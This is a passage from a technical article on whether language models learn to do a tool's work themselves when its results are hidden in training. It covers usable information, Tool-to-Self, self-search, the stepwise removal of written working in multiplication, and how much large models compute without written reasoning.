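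Once training has got that far, one of the bank's records still pushes the model towards 412 and the next towards 87. These pushes cancel on average, but the model receives them one batch at a time, and they don't shrink as training goes on. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that the pushes gradually lead the model to store links between particular questions and particular hidden solutions.

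In their experiment, accuracy on separate questions peaked within the first 10 to 20 of 100 training steps and then declined. Over the 100 steps, the model's outputs increasingly mentioned a "reference solution" that it couldn't see. The gap between the two copies' predictions barely narrowed, but it narrowed steadily when the grader was a larger model with no extra information. These results fit the idea of a floor but are weaker evidence for stored links, because a model can mention a reference solution without recalling one, for example if it has only learned the better-informed copy's way of writing.

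Large models have plenty of room to memorise. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates their capacity at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates about 0.8 with a different set-up. A million door codes amount to about 10 million bits, which would take up roughly 3 to 13 million parameters, a tiny part of a 7-billion-parameter model.

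Too little practice is more likely to prevent memorising. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), several models trained through a small set of added weights had stored nothing measurable from the largest sets of random text after as many as 16,000 steps. Training one of them, Qwen2.5-0.5B, still cut its prediction loss on unseen random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840. The model had learned what such sequences look like in general without memorising any of them, much as the bank's model can learn the usual range of balances without learning any customer's balance.

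### What a limited model can use

An ideal model can compute any function of $X$, but a real one can't. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore replace the ideal model with the best member of a limited set of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(A\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f(A\mid X)\right]$$

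*Conditional probing* (2021) extends the idea to what one source adds for a predictor that already has another. Applied to a tool's result, the measure is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to A\mid X)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(A\mid X)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(A\mid X,R)$$

Xu and colleagues use encryption to illustrate the difference between classical and usable information. A reader with unlimited computing power can recover a message from its encrypted form, so in the classical theory the two contain the same information. The encrypted form is nearly useless to other readers until somebody decrypts it. Processing a text can therefore increase its usable information, even though it can't increase its classical information. A calculator can do this too. Adding the result 1776 to "37*48" gives an ideal reader no new information, but it gives a great deal of usable information to a reader who can't multiply.

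A model that can't multiply and guesses evenly among a thousand possible totals has a loss of 6.9 on the shop's total, the same as its loss on a hidden door code. So at the start of training, you can't tell from the loss which record the model could learn to complete. On new records, though, only the loss on the total can fall to zero.

How much a result adds depends on which predictors are in $\mathcal{V}$. If the set includes every possible setting of the model's weights, a single setting that can multiply brings the added loss to zero. If it includes only the settings that training is likely to reach, the added loss may stay high. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* seems to use the narrower standard, since it lists the final answer to a mathematics problem among the things a student can't reconstruct, even though the problem determines the answer.

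Some functions are much harder to compute in one direction than the other. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from their product. If a developer hides the output of a program that factors large numbers, the visible text still determines that output, but a model is very unlikely to learn to produce it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports such an asymmetry with Rule 30, which repeatedly rewrites a row of zeros and ones based on neighbouring digits. When a language model learned to predict the row after eight rewrites, its loss reached the theoretical minimum. Its loss stayed above the minimum when it had to work back from the final row to the first.

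Finzi and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to redaction, in which they hid $h$ of the 32 starting digits and trained a model to predict the row after four rewrites. The loss settled at $h$ bits, as the condition predicts, but the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with $h$. One would expect this growth if the model tries every combination of the missing digits and eliminates those that don't fit the output it has read so far.

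Even when the model can't work out a hidden result in advance, training can teach it to infer the result from later clues and use it to predict the rest. The bank's model can't predict the balance of 412, but after reading it, the model can learn to predict that a 400-dollar payment will clear. This skill doesn't help the model produce a balance when tested without the tool, and it also leads a model to rely on a number it has just made up.

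Size also affects what a model can work out. Hossain and colleagues took attempts at mathematics problems that had ended in wrong answers, cut them off partway, and let the model continue with or without the solution in view. A 1.7-billion-parameter model reached the right answer in 77% of continuations with the solution and 37% without it. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 67% and 50%. Seeing the solution seems to have helped the larger model less because it could work out more on its own.

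That comparison probably overstates the change. Giving the larger model an empty solution lowered its score from 50% to 41%, so the altered prompt alone did some harm. With the empty solution as the baseline, the advantage of seeing a real one fell from 40 points to 26, not to 17.

Results with spatial tools support the same conclusion. Zhou and colleagues found that models of different sizes performed similarly when they had the tools, but models with 27 and 35 billion parameters reproduced the tools' work much better than one with 8 billion. More training data also increased absorption after tool use had stopped improving.

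### When the tool sees more than the model

*One Symptom, Three Levers* describes a robotics example in which researchers first trained a program to drive a car using the exact positions of everything around it. They then trained a second program, which had only a camera, to imitate the first. This worked because the camera images contained enough information to work out the positions. The review contrasts this example with work proving that imitation produces poor behaviour when the program being imitated acts on something the imitator can't observe.

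A tool that enlarges part of a photograph starts from the same file as the model, as in the camera case, but it can show details the model can't see. A vision model often shrinks a large photograph before processing it, while the tool works on the original, so a street sign that is legible in the file may be a grey smudge in the model's version. Cui and colleagues therefore classify questions instead of tools.

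They begin with questions that a tool can repair, meaning that the model answers wrongly alone and correctly once it has the tool's result. For each one, they shrink the picture as the model would, stretch it back to its original size and run the tool again on this degraded copy. The test is whether

$$\hat{y}\big(T(U(\Phi_B(I)),\,c)\big)=y^{*}$$

Here $I$ is the picture, $\Phi_B$ shrinks it to the model's limit of $B$ pixels, and $U$ stretches it back. The tool $T$ runs with arguments $c$, $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer after reading the result, and $y^{*}$ is the correct answer.

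If the answer is still correct, the question is *computation-bound*, because the shrunken picture still contains the evidence and the tool only had to find, read or convert it. If the answer is now wrong, the question is *information-bound*, because the tool had supplied something that the model never received. The same tool can do either, depending on the question and the size of the picture.

The test can be wrong in either direction. A tool built for sharp pictures may fail on a blurred copy that still contains the evidence. A specialised text reader may succeed on a copy whose letters the model loses in its first layers.

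Cui and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train models with readable tool results or with no tools, from the same starting point and on the same data. They ran each version four times. The models with tools learned faster and reached a higher peak (0.76, compared with 0.72) but then declined, while the others kept improving. The tool's contribution to accuracy peaked at 0.064 at step 125 and later fell to 0.036. To find out whether the models had learned to do some of the tools' work, they counted the repairable questions that a model trained with tools got right without them but a model trained without tools got wrong.

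On computation-bound questions, this share rose to about 0.19 near step 163 and ended at 0.14. On information-bound questions it stayed around 0.02, which the researchers treat as noise. The share shifted from one level to the other when the decisive detail was about the size of one patch, the small square of the picture that the model encodes as a unit.

They also raised the resolution for the information-bound questions so that the model could see the missing detail. The share absorbed then came close to the share for computation-bound questions. This is the best direct support for the condition, because the questions and tools stayed the same and only what the model could see changed.

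The 0.14 is harder to interpret because it counts questions that only the tool-trained model answered, without subtracting those that only the other model answered. Two equally able models will disagree on some questions, especially ones that are hard but possible, so part of the 0.14 may be ordinary variation between training runs. The 0.02 is a poor guide to that variation because neither model can see the evidence in those questions. A better baseline would be the same count between two runs without tools, on computation-bound questions. Ma and colleagues found that training with crops added almost nothing to tool-free ability, perhaps partly because they compared total scores rather than using a one-sided count.

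### Training on the hidden results

Tool-to-Self, Cui and colleagues' method of gradual withdrawal, also trains on the results it hides, so it is not pure redaction. They first filtered out questions that couldn't teach the model anything recoverable, keeping the computation-bound ones, raising the resolution of the others until they passed the test, and discarding those that never did. They also ran the tools on the degraded copies to produce the training results, so the model could in principle work out every result from what it saw. The tools were a text reader, a program that turns charts into tables, and an object finder that crops what it finds.

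Fine-tuning came next, on trajectories with readable results. Its loss was

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rest}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{results}}$$

where the first term covers the text the model should write and the second covers the tools' results. The second term is exactly what loss masking would remove.

The reinforcement learning lasted 600 steps, and the researchers phased out the tools at a constant rate over the first 500. The reward for matching a hidden result counted half as much as the reward for a correct answer. A copy of the model that could read the real result also supplied word-by-word targets for the reasoning that followed. The researchers gave these targets a small weight and ignored them when the copy got the answer wrong.

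The table shows the effect of leaving parts out. The absorbed share is the same one-sided count as before, measured on computation-bound questions at the end of training. The last column gives the score for the model's own versions of the results, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Version | Average test score | Absorbed share | Match with real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without tools | 70.8 | – | – |
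| Full method | 74.3 | 0.42 | 0.783 |
| No result prediction in fine-tuning | 71.5 | 0.18 | 0.486 |
| No reward for matching the result | 73.0 | 0.30 | 0.618 |
| No targets from the informed copy | 73.6 | 0.35 | 0.721 |
| Neither of those two signals | 72.1 | 0.16 | 0.552 |
| Tools switched off abruptly at step 250 | 72.5 | 0.27 | 0.665 |
| Tools always available, with a charge per call | 71.9 | 0.13 | – |

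Without the two reinforcement-learning signals taken from the hidden results, the absorbed share was 0.16, close to the 0.14 from ordinary training with readable results. All these questions were computation-bound, so being able to work out a result from the picture is necessary for absorption but not enough. The 0.16 version had still practised predicting the results during fine-tuning, and no version removed all three uses of the hidden results, so the experiment doesn't show how much hiding them achieves alone.

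Time without the tool doesn't explain the differences either. The model that lost its tools at step 250 trained without them for 350 steps, compared with 100 for the full method, but it absorbed less. It probably had to rely on its own results before they were good enough. Penalizing each call worked even less well, perhaps because a model can avoid the penalty by no longer calling the tool, even if it hasn't learned to compute the results itself.

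The gain over training without tools also appears in the average test score, so it can't be an effect of the one-sided count. The full method also kept a lead over the original model on three tests when both models had 256 attempts at each question. If training had only made the model more reliable at what it could already do, the lead should have shrunk towards zero with that many attempts.

Cui and colleagues attribute their smaller advantage over rival methods on V* and HR-Bench to detail lost when images are shrunk. That may be true of HR-Bench, but shrinking can't have removed most of the evidence on V*. Their model scored 85.2% there and the one trained without tools scored 73.3%, the largest gap on any of their percentage-scored tests.

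### Calculators and code

A calculator's result depends only on the call, so it is computation-bound as long as the model can still read the full call, including its numbers. This condition can fail when one tool's result is used in another call. Suppose the shop's model looks up the price of a box and then multiplies it by 37. If the developer hides both results and removes the price from the second call, the product becomes information-bound, even though a calculator produced it. The product would stay computation-bound if a later sentence mentioned the price before the total appeared.

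A code interpreter returns both kinds of result. Sorting a list that appears in the question is computation-bound. Anything that depends on the clock, a random number or a website is information-bound, and so is reading a file, unless the file's contents appear earlier in the record. A single reply can combine the two kinds. For example, if the reply contains a division-by-zero error and a running time, the model could work out the error from the program, but not how many milliseconds the program ran before failing.

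A model may be able to work out what a tool's reply means without being able to predict its exact wording. Yang and colleagues make this point about worked solutions, whose exact text remains uncertain because a question may have one right answer but many valid ways to reach it. If later text repeats a long program output word for word, hiding the original output may leave the model with a loss that reflects arbitrary formatting as well as missing skill.

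Programs also differ widely in how much computation they require. If a loop runs a million times, its output is still computation-bound, because the visible code determines it. But a model may have no shortcut and far too few layers or words to follow the loop, in which case it can't compute the result in practice.

### Search and what the model remembers

Whether the model can work out a hidden result also depends on what it remembers from earlier training. The question "Where was Napoleon born?" doesn't contain the answer, Ajaccio, but most language models already know it, so for them a search result that gives the answer is not information-bound. If $M$ stands for what the model remembers, the added loss is $I(A;R\mid X,M)$, which is zero for facts the model can recall and large for those it never learned.

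Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SSRL*, measured how well a model's memory can replace a search engine. Their models wrote a search query, then the search results, then an answer, with no outside help. With 1,024 attempts per question, Llama-3.1-8B got 87.2% of one set of two-step questions right at least once, two and a half times its rate on a single attempt.

That figure is an upper limit, because with so many attempts a model can get some answers right by luck. A correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts is also of little use if the model can't identify it. Choosing the most common answer barely improved on a single attempt, because the models often repeated the same mistake.

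Fan and colleagues then trained the models with a method they called Self-Search RL, which used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and keeping to the format of queries and results. Masking the self-written results from the loss improved the scores, as it had with results from real search engines. For the final tests, they also replaced the self-written results with real ones from Google or a local collection of texts. The table gives average exact-match scores on six sets of questions.

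| Model | Before training, from memory (%) | After training, from memory (%) | After training, best with real search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.7 | 35.2 | 41.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0 | 43.1 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.7 | 26.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4 | 30.2 | 47.9 |

All four models became much better at answering from memory. The two Llama models even beat versions of themselves that Fan and colleagues had trained with methods from Jin's and Sun's groups and tested with Google search. The best of those versions scored 34.0% for the smaller Llama model and 41.5% for the larger one.

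The test questions differed from the training questions, so most of the improvement must come from better recall of facts the models had already stored and from better answer formatting. Writing out a query and imagined results seems to help with recall, since the same Llama models scored only 26.5% and 38.6% after reinforcement learning with ordinary reasoning. A developer who hides search results from a model may get the same kind of benefit without teaching the model any new facts.

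Real search still added 7 to 18 points for three of the four models, which roughly indicates how much information was missing from their memories. It lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B, and Fan and colleagues suggest that this model had trouble using text that differed from the search results it generated itself. They also note that a trained model's knowledge is fixed. Making 1,024 attempts instead of one therefore doesn't help it answer a question about this morning's exchange rate.

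Changes in the models' certainty gave some indication of where their knowledge ended. Fan and colleagues let a model use its own results when it became more certain while writing a query, and ran a real search when it became less certain. This cut the number of searches by 20 to 42%. The average score changed by less than two points for three of the models but fell from 46.8% to 43.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, which had gained the most from real search.

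### Private databases

The contents of a private database are usually information-bound in the strict sense, because a value such as a customer's balance appears neither in the question nor in the model's training text. But classifying the whole database as information-bound would miss values that the model could work out. The total of an order is computation-bound if the conversation lists every item and price, and so is a balance if the record shows the opening balance and each later transaction.

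A small added loss doesn't prove that the model can work out the result from what it still sees, either. Suppose a lookup returns "active" for 90% of accounts and "frozen" for the rest, and nothing in the conversation shows which is which. If the later text repeats the status, hiding it adds only about half a bit of loss per record, compared with 10 bits for a door code. A model that always answers "active" will be right 90% of the time without having learned anything about the accounts, but it will give the wrong answer to every customer whose account is frozen.

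## Whether training can find the computation

A redacted record can contain everything needed to work out the missing result and still not teach a model to do so. Training changes the weights in small steps that each lower the loss, so it reaches weights that multiply correctly only if a series of small improvements leads to them. Such weights may exist even if training on questions and answers never reaches them.

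Long multiplication is the clearest example, because researchers have found such settings another way, by first training a model with written working and then removing the working.

### Removing the working a little at a time

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea using three models. A teacher wrote out the partial products of each multiplication, a second model learned to predict the teacher's internal states from the question alone, and a third turned the predicted states into an answer. GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model, got 96% of five-digit by five-digit products right this way without writing any steps, compared with 2% after ordinary training on questions and answers. The method seemed to need a lot of data, so the researchers generated 808,000 training problems for each length of number.

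*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) describes a simpler procedure that needs only one model. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.) The model first learns to write the reasoning and the answer. The researchers then delete the reasoning a few tokens at a time, starting from the beginning, until the answer comes straight after the question.

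They write all numbers backwards, units first. For 12 × 34, the model reads 21 × 43 and learns to write 84 + 063, which is 48 + 360 reversed, and then 804, which is 408 reversed. The first deletion removes the 8 of 84, the next removes the 4, and so on. The loss at training step $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(t)=-\log P_\theta\big(y,\;z_{1+\min(s(t),m)},\dots,z_m\mid x\big)$$

where $x$ is the question, $z_1,\dots,z_m$ are the tokens of working, $y$ is the answer and $s(t)$ is the number of tokens deleted so far. The schedule is a straight line in whole tokens:

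$$s(t)=\left\lfloor \Delta\,\frac{t}{T}\right\rfloor$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in one pass through the data, and $\Delta$, the number of tokens deleted per pass, was 8. A nine-digit by nine-digit problem has 246 tokens of working, so deleting all of it takes about 31 passes.

Each deletion makes the loss jump, because the model has not been trained without that token. Deng and colleagues reduce the jumps with *removal smoothing*, which deletes a random number $o$ of extra tokens, with probability proportional to $e^{-\lambda o}$. At their setting of $\lambda=4$, $o$ is zero 98% of the time, so the model only occasionally trains on the next stage early. They also reset the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, after each deletion, because it scales its updates using a running record of past gradients that is out of date once the loss has changed.

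The table shows the share of products that GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model, got exactly right.

| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working, which the model also writes in the test | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Questions and answers only | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The 2023 method | 0.97 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Stepwise removal | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

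The model trained with stepwise removal and the model trained on questions and answers have the same architecture, and both have to answer directly in the test. So some setting of GPT-2 Small's weights multiplies nine-digit numbers almost perfectly, and training on questions and answers did not find it.

The procedure is fragile. On seven-digit numbers, even the full method fell to zero accuracy before recovering. Without smoothing, accuracy collapsed after about 50 deletions and did not fully recover, and leaving out the optimizer resets caused a similar collapse later. Deleting 16 tokens per pass instead of 8 also failed. Deleting the working from its end did much worse than deleting it from the beginning. Deng and colleagues suspect that deleting from the end leaves the model only a few positions in the text where it can do the missing work, whereas deleting from the beginning lets it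 spread the work over the whole question.

Success also depends on the random seed. Of two runs on nine-digit numbers that differed only in their seed, one failed once all the working had been removed. Stepwise removal can therefore reach 0.99, but a single run may not.

GPT-2 Small never learned to multiply two eleven-digit numbers with all of the working removed. With only part of it removed, the model still got more than 70% of products right and ran four times as fast as with full working. A different format for the working reached 0.95 accuracy on nine-digit numbers but also failed at eleven digits.

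The gains on GSM8K's word problems were smaller. The training set had about 378,000 problems, most of which GPT-4 had written.

| Model | Questions and answers only | Stepwise removal | Working written in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

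For GPT-2 Medium, stepwise removal closed two thirds of the gap between answering directly and writing out the working, but for Phi-3 it closed less than a tenth. Results were probably weaker on word problems than on multiplication partly because each word problem needs its own sequence of operations, while multiplication always follows the same procedure. The larger models may also have had too little practice, since Deng and colleagues stopped each run after 200 passes through the data or 24 hours on one processor, whichever came first.

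### How the successful network multiplies

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, analyzed the inner workings of a network that had learned by stepwise removal. The smallest case they found in which stepwise removal works and ordinary training fails was a two-layer network multiplying two four-digit numbers. They trained this network from scratch on 80,800 products. Each layer had four attention heads, components that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one.

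The network got all 1,000 test products right when trained with stepwise removal, but fewer than 1% with ordinary training on the same products. A twelve-layer network with ordinary training also got fewer than 1% right. GPT-2 Small scored 0.29 on numbers of the same length, but it had already been trained on ordinary text and was then trained on ten times as many products, so its score is hard to compare with these results.

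Working out one digit by hand shows what the network has to learn. Take 8331 × 5015, which is 41,779,965. Call the digits of the first number $a_0=1$, $a_1=3$, $a_2=3$ and $a_3=8$, counting from the right, and those of the second $b_0=5$, $b_1=1$, $b_2=0$ and $b_3=5$. The running total at position $k$ is

$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j+\left\lfloor\frac{\hat c_{k-1}}{10}\right\rfloor$$

The answer's digit at that position is the last digit of $\hat c_k$, and the rest carries over to the next position.

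| Position | Products | Carry from the right | Running total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 = 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1×1 + 3×5 = 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 = 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 3 | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 = 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |

The digit at position 3 would be 8 without the carry, and the carry depends on the products further right. This digit therefore depends on all eight digits of the question and on ten products. The units digit depends on only one product, and the leading 4 is easy to guess from 8×5.

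The successful network spreads this work over its two layers. In the first, each head reads one digit from each number and stores the pair at the current position in the text. When the network writes a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer read the relevant pairs from those positions. For the 9 at position 2, the network stores the pair for 3×5 when it reads the first digit of the second number (the units digit, since the numbers run backwards), and the pairs for 3×1 and 1×0 two digits later. It retrieves them when it needs to write the 9, along with pairs stored elsewhere that determine the carry. The positions of the question replace the missing written working, which fits Deng's explanation of why training should remove the working starting from its beginning.

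A head stores a pair by adding two vectors. If it gives a share $\alpha$ of its attention to $a_i$ and the rest to $b_j$, its output is roughly

$$\alpha A_i+(1-\alpha)B_j$$

where $A_i$ and $B_j$ are the vectors that the head produces for the two digits. Plotted in three dimensions, some heads' outputs form a cluster for each value of one digit, and inside each cluster the values of the other digit repeat the same shape on a smaller scale. The sum records which two digits are involved, and later parts of the network presumably turn that into the product's value.

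The network's final layer also places the even digits at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of a second, parallel pentagon. Bai and colleagues found no obvious pattern of this kind in the network that failed.

Two further tests support this account. The researchers changed one digit of the question at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the failed network, the middle digits of the answer did not change correctly when the earlier digits they depend on changed. The researchers also tried to read the running total, such as the 49 above, from each network's internal state with a simple linear formula. This worked much better for the successful network.

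### Why ordinary training stalls

Under ordinary training, the network quickly learned the answer's two rightmost digits and its leading digit. It learned the third digit from the right later, and never learned the four in the middle. Those four digits accounted for nearly all the remaining loss and therefore nearly all the gradient, yet their loss stayed flat. By the end, about 81% of individual digits were right, but almost every product contained at least one mistake.

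Bai and colleagues conclude that training had settled in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. A plausible reason is that getting one more product right for a middle digit barely lowers the loss. Even someone who knows nine of the ten products behind the 9 at position 3 can't predict the last digit of the total with much confidence. Written working avoids this problem because each partial product is its own training target.

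To test their diagnosis, the researchers added a second loss to ordinary training. Two heads in the second layer had to predict the running total at each position:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{text}}+\lambda\cdot\frac12\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac18\sum_{k=0}^{7}\big(z_k^{h}-\hat c_k\big)^2$$

where $z_k^h$ is the prediction that a simple linear formula makes from head $h$ at position $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added loss. For position 3 in the example, the target is 49. With this addition, the two-layer network got 99% of products right. It learned the outer digits first and worked inwards, and it stored and retrieved pairs in a similar way, though one head also learned to look at all the necessary digits at once.

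Bai and colleagues describe this as learning without a chain of thought, and the text doesn't contain one. But somebody still has to calculate and supply the running total, which is an intermediate result, just as written working is. A redacted calculator record supplies only numbers that come after the multiplication is finished.

Learning the easy digits may also help a network learn the hard ones. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small networks to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, and these also learned the answer from both ends inwards. In a separate experiment on adding four numbers, they left the thousands digit of the sum out of the loss. The network never learned the other three digits, and its error rate on them stayed near 90%, the rate for random guessing. It wrote its sums backwards, so the thousands digit came last,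 but the network needed training on that digit to learn the ones before it. If the same holds for multiplication, leaving part of a number out of the loss could prevent a model from learning the rest.

Mixing short numbers with long ones can also help a model learn multiplication, even without intermediate values. Deng and colleagues cite two earlier projects that did this while training on answers alone. In one, a 2-billion-parameter model reached 0.90 on five-digit by five-digit products. In the other, a GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits. Short products probably let the model learn gradually, which a training set of only long products doesn't.

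### Whether the layout is to blame

Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that digits in multiplication depend on distant ones because the numbers are written in a line, as they are for a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In the long multiplication that children learn, every step involves only a few neighbouring digits. Wei calls the distance a mirage because it disappears when the digits are arranged differently, and he rejects the view that it explains why multiplication is hard.

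He writes both numbers in binary and puts the product of every pair of digits in its own cell of a grid. At each step the entries move diagonally towards the first column. Each cell of that column keeps a 0 or a 1 and passes any carry to the cell below, so every cell needs information only from its immediate neighbours. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of two to six bits. It then got every test product right at lengths of up to 4,096 bits, 683 times the longest it had trained on.

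The grid alone did not achieve this. Wei gave the same grid to five other networks, three of them Transformers, and all five failed on longer numbers. They had learned to predict a single step perfectly but could not repeat it reliably. Wei therefore attributes the failures to both the layout and the architecture, and regards the two as one choice.

The small network also had a good deal of help. Its grid started with all the partial products filled in, so it only had to move, add and carry. Wei trained it on correct single steps from random stages of the calculation, which gave it intermediate values to learn from, as the successful networks in Deng's and Bai's experiments had. Wei's experiment also covered only binary numbers, and it tested whether a rule extends to much longer numbers, whereas Bai and colleagues tested new numbers of the same length. Wei accepts that Transformers have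 enough capacity for the same-length task.

A developer with redacted records is training a Transformer on lines of text, so the distance between digits is an obstacle whatever causes it. The grid also replaces distance with extra steps. Multiplying two $n$-bit numbers on it takes about $n+2$ steps, and a Transformer's layers limit how many steps it can take in one pass.

### Depth, size and room to write

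Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* measures this limit as the longest chain of dependent operations a model can carry out without passing through readable text. The length of the chain matters more than the total amount of work. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers involves 81 partial products, but a network can compute them in parallel at different positions. This helps explain how GPT-2 Small's twelve layers could replace 246 tokens of intermediate steps.

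Writing the answer backwards, units digit first, probably helps as well. The model makes a new pass through its layers for each digit, and the units digit needs the least work. The shop's record writes 1791 with the leading digit first. A leading digit can depend on every carry, so the model has to finish more of the calculation before it writes anything. The evidence is mixed, because the addition networks in *Shattered Compositionality* learned faster when they wrote sums in the usual order.

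The model may have failed at eleven digits because twelve layers are too few, or because it needed a slower schedule or more training time. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Bai's twelve-layer network showed that extra layers don't help when training is stuck. But size did help models trained on short and long numbers together. Their accuracy on five-digit by five-digit products was 0.56 with 100 million parameters, 0.60 with 500 million and 0.90 with 2 billion. A larger network may help only when the training examples include easier problems to build on.

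Written steps get around the depth limit only if each step is small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes very small models that learned to write out partial products but still scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. Given 983 × 43, one model split the problem correctly into products such as 900 × 40 and correctly calculated the ones it wrote out. It then had to add them all at once, because the training format had no steps for adding them one at a time, and it wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269.

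### What current large models do without written steps

All of these networks are tiny by current standards. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 large models on 1,000 four-digit by four-digit products. The models saw ten examples and then had to answer immediately. Four models got more than 90% right, led by Qwen3.5-397B with 99.3% and GPT-5.5 with 98.5%. Six scored between 61% and 77%, and the other three between 31.5% and 42.2%. The researchers warn against ranking the models by these figures because they could not control how each provider ran its model.

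GPT-4 scored 4% on products of this length in Deng's 2024 comparison, so the best large models have improved greatly. We can't tell from the scores how they learned. Their training data may well have included worked calculations as well as bare answers, and both short and long products.

A broader measure is the time horizon, which is how long a problem can take a human before a model's success rate falls to half. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute test in which models answered competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute adds that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. The human times can also be rough. An earlier measurement, Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*,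 used another model's estimates of how long a typical contestant would take.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure between 8 minutes and an hour for a wider set of tasks. The range depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks, which were added because it scored 98% or more on ten of the real test sets. Without the imaginary sets, the best estimate for short-answer tasks rises from about 19 minutes to two and a half hours.

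Astra solved all 500 short arithmetic problems and 77% of the competition mathematics problems, but only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which combine arithmetic with a sudoku-like grid. Its score on the competition problems rose by about 12 points when the prompt also contained the unrelated numbers from 1 to 500. The extra positions may give the model more places to store partial results, as the question did for Bai's network.

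### Consequences for redacted records

None of these researchers trained a model on redacted tool records, so what their results imply for redaction is a matter of inference.

Redaction normally hides the result from the first training step onward. For a long product, this resembles the training on questions and answers that left GPT-2 Small at 0.00. Hiding the result in a gradually rising share of records probably wouldn't help much, because a calculator returns a product without any working. The model would only practise copying the product until it disappeared. In the Countdown experiment, a model whose calculator was gradually withdrawn did no better on single attempts than one that never had a calculator. Tool-to-Self's gradual schedule did work, but it was combined with direct training on the hidden results.

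To use stepwise removal, a developer would have to replace each calculator call with written working, train the model to produce that working, and then delete it step by step, starting from the beginning. The training loss must include whatever working remains, so loss masking would remove the model's practice at producing it.

How much a model can already do probably matters more than the schedule. A large model that multiplies four-digit numbers in one pass can almost certainly multiply 37 by 48. Redacting 1776 from its records would give it practice at a skill it already has, and masking the number would be too late to prevent it from learning that skill. A small model that has never learned to multiply would have to learn the whole method from the totals alone.

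That is unlikely for long numbers because there are too few examples. Deng's models were trained on 808,000 products of a single length, and Bai's network failed when trained on 80,800 with only the answers. The tool-use datasets that developers have fine-tuned on contain between a few thousand and some tens of thousands of trajectories, and few of those are likely to involve long multiplication. Real records do have the advantage of mixing easy calculations with hard ones, so a small model might learn short products from them, but not long ones.

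In a redacted record, the model can't write any steps between the placeholder and the total, but it can still store partial results at those positions. Astra's gain from irrelevant numbers suggests that a longer placeholder might help a little, though nobody seems to have tried one. Tool withdrawal leaves much more room for computation because the model can write out its working after the call, which is far easier to learn than computing everything in one pass. But since reward can't strengthen behavior that never occurs, the model will learn to write out these steps only if it sometimes does so already.

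## Testing for absorption and choosing what to redact

Suppose the shop's developer has trained a model on redacted records and wants to know whether it learned to multiply. The developer can switch off the calculator and ask the model for some totals, but the score is easy to misread because several other changes in a model look like absorption.

### Switching the tool off

A tester can switch a tool off by deleting its description from the prompt, or by leaving the description in and refusing the calls. Deleting it is fairer, since a tool that was described but forbidden lowered the scores of Ma's untrained models. *PRIOR* (2026) runs 6,431 questions with the tools and again with their descriptions deleted. A small gap between the two scores could mean that the model has absorbed the tools' work, or just that it rarely calls them, since a question it answers directly counts in both scores.

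A model can also make fewer tool calls and give more correct answers without absorption. In *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own attempts, with a teacher model grading every token. They tested it on competition mathematics with and without a code interpreter.

| Training | With the interpreter (%) | Without it (%) |
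|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 42.4 |
| Mathematics in plain language | 38.0 | 41.3 |
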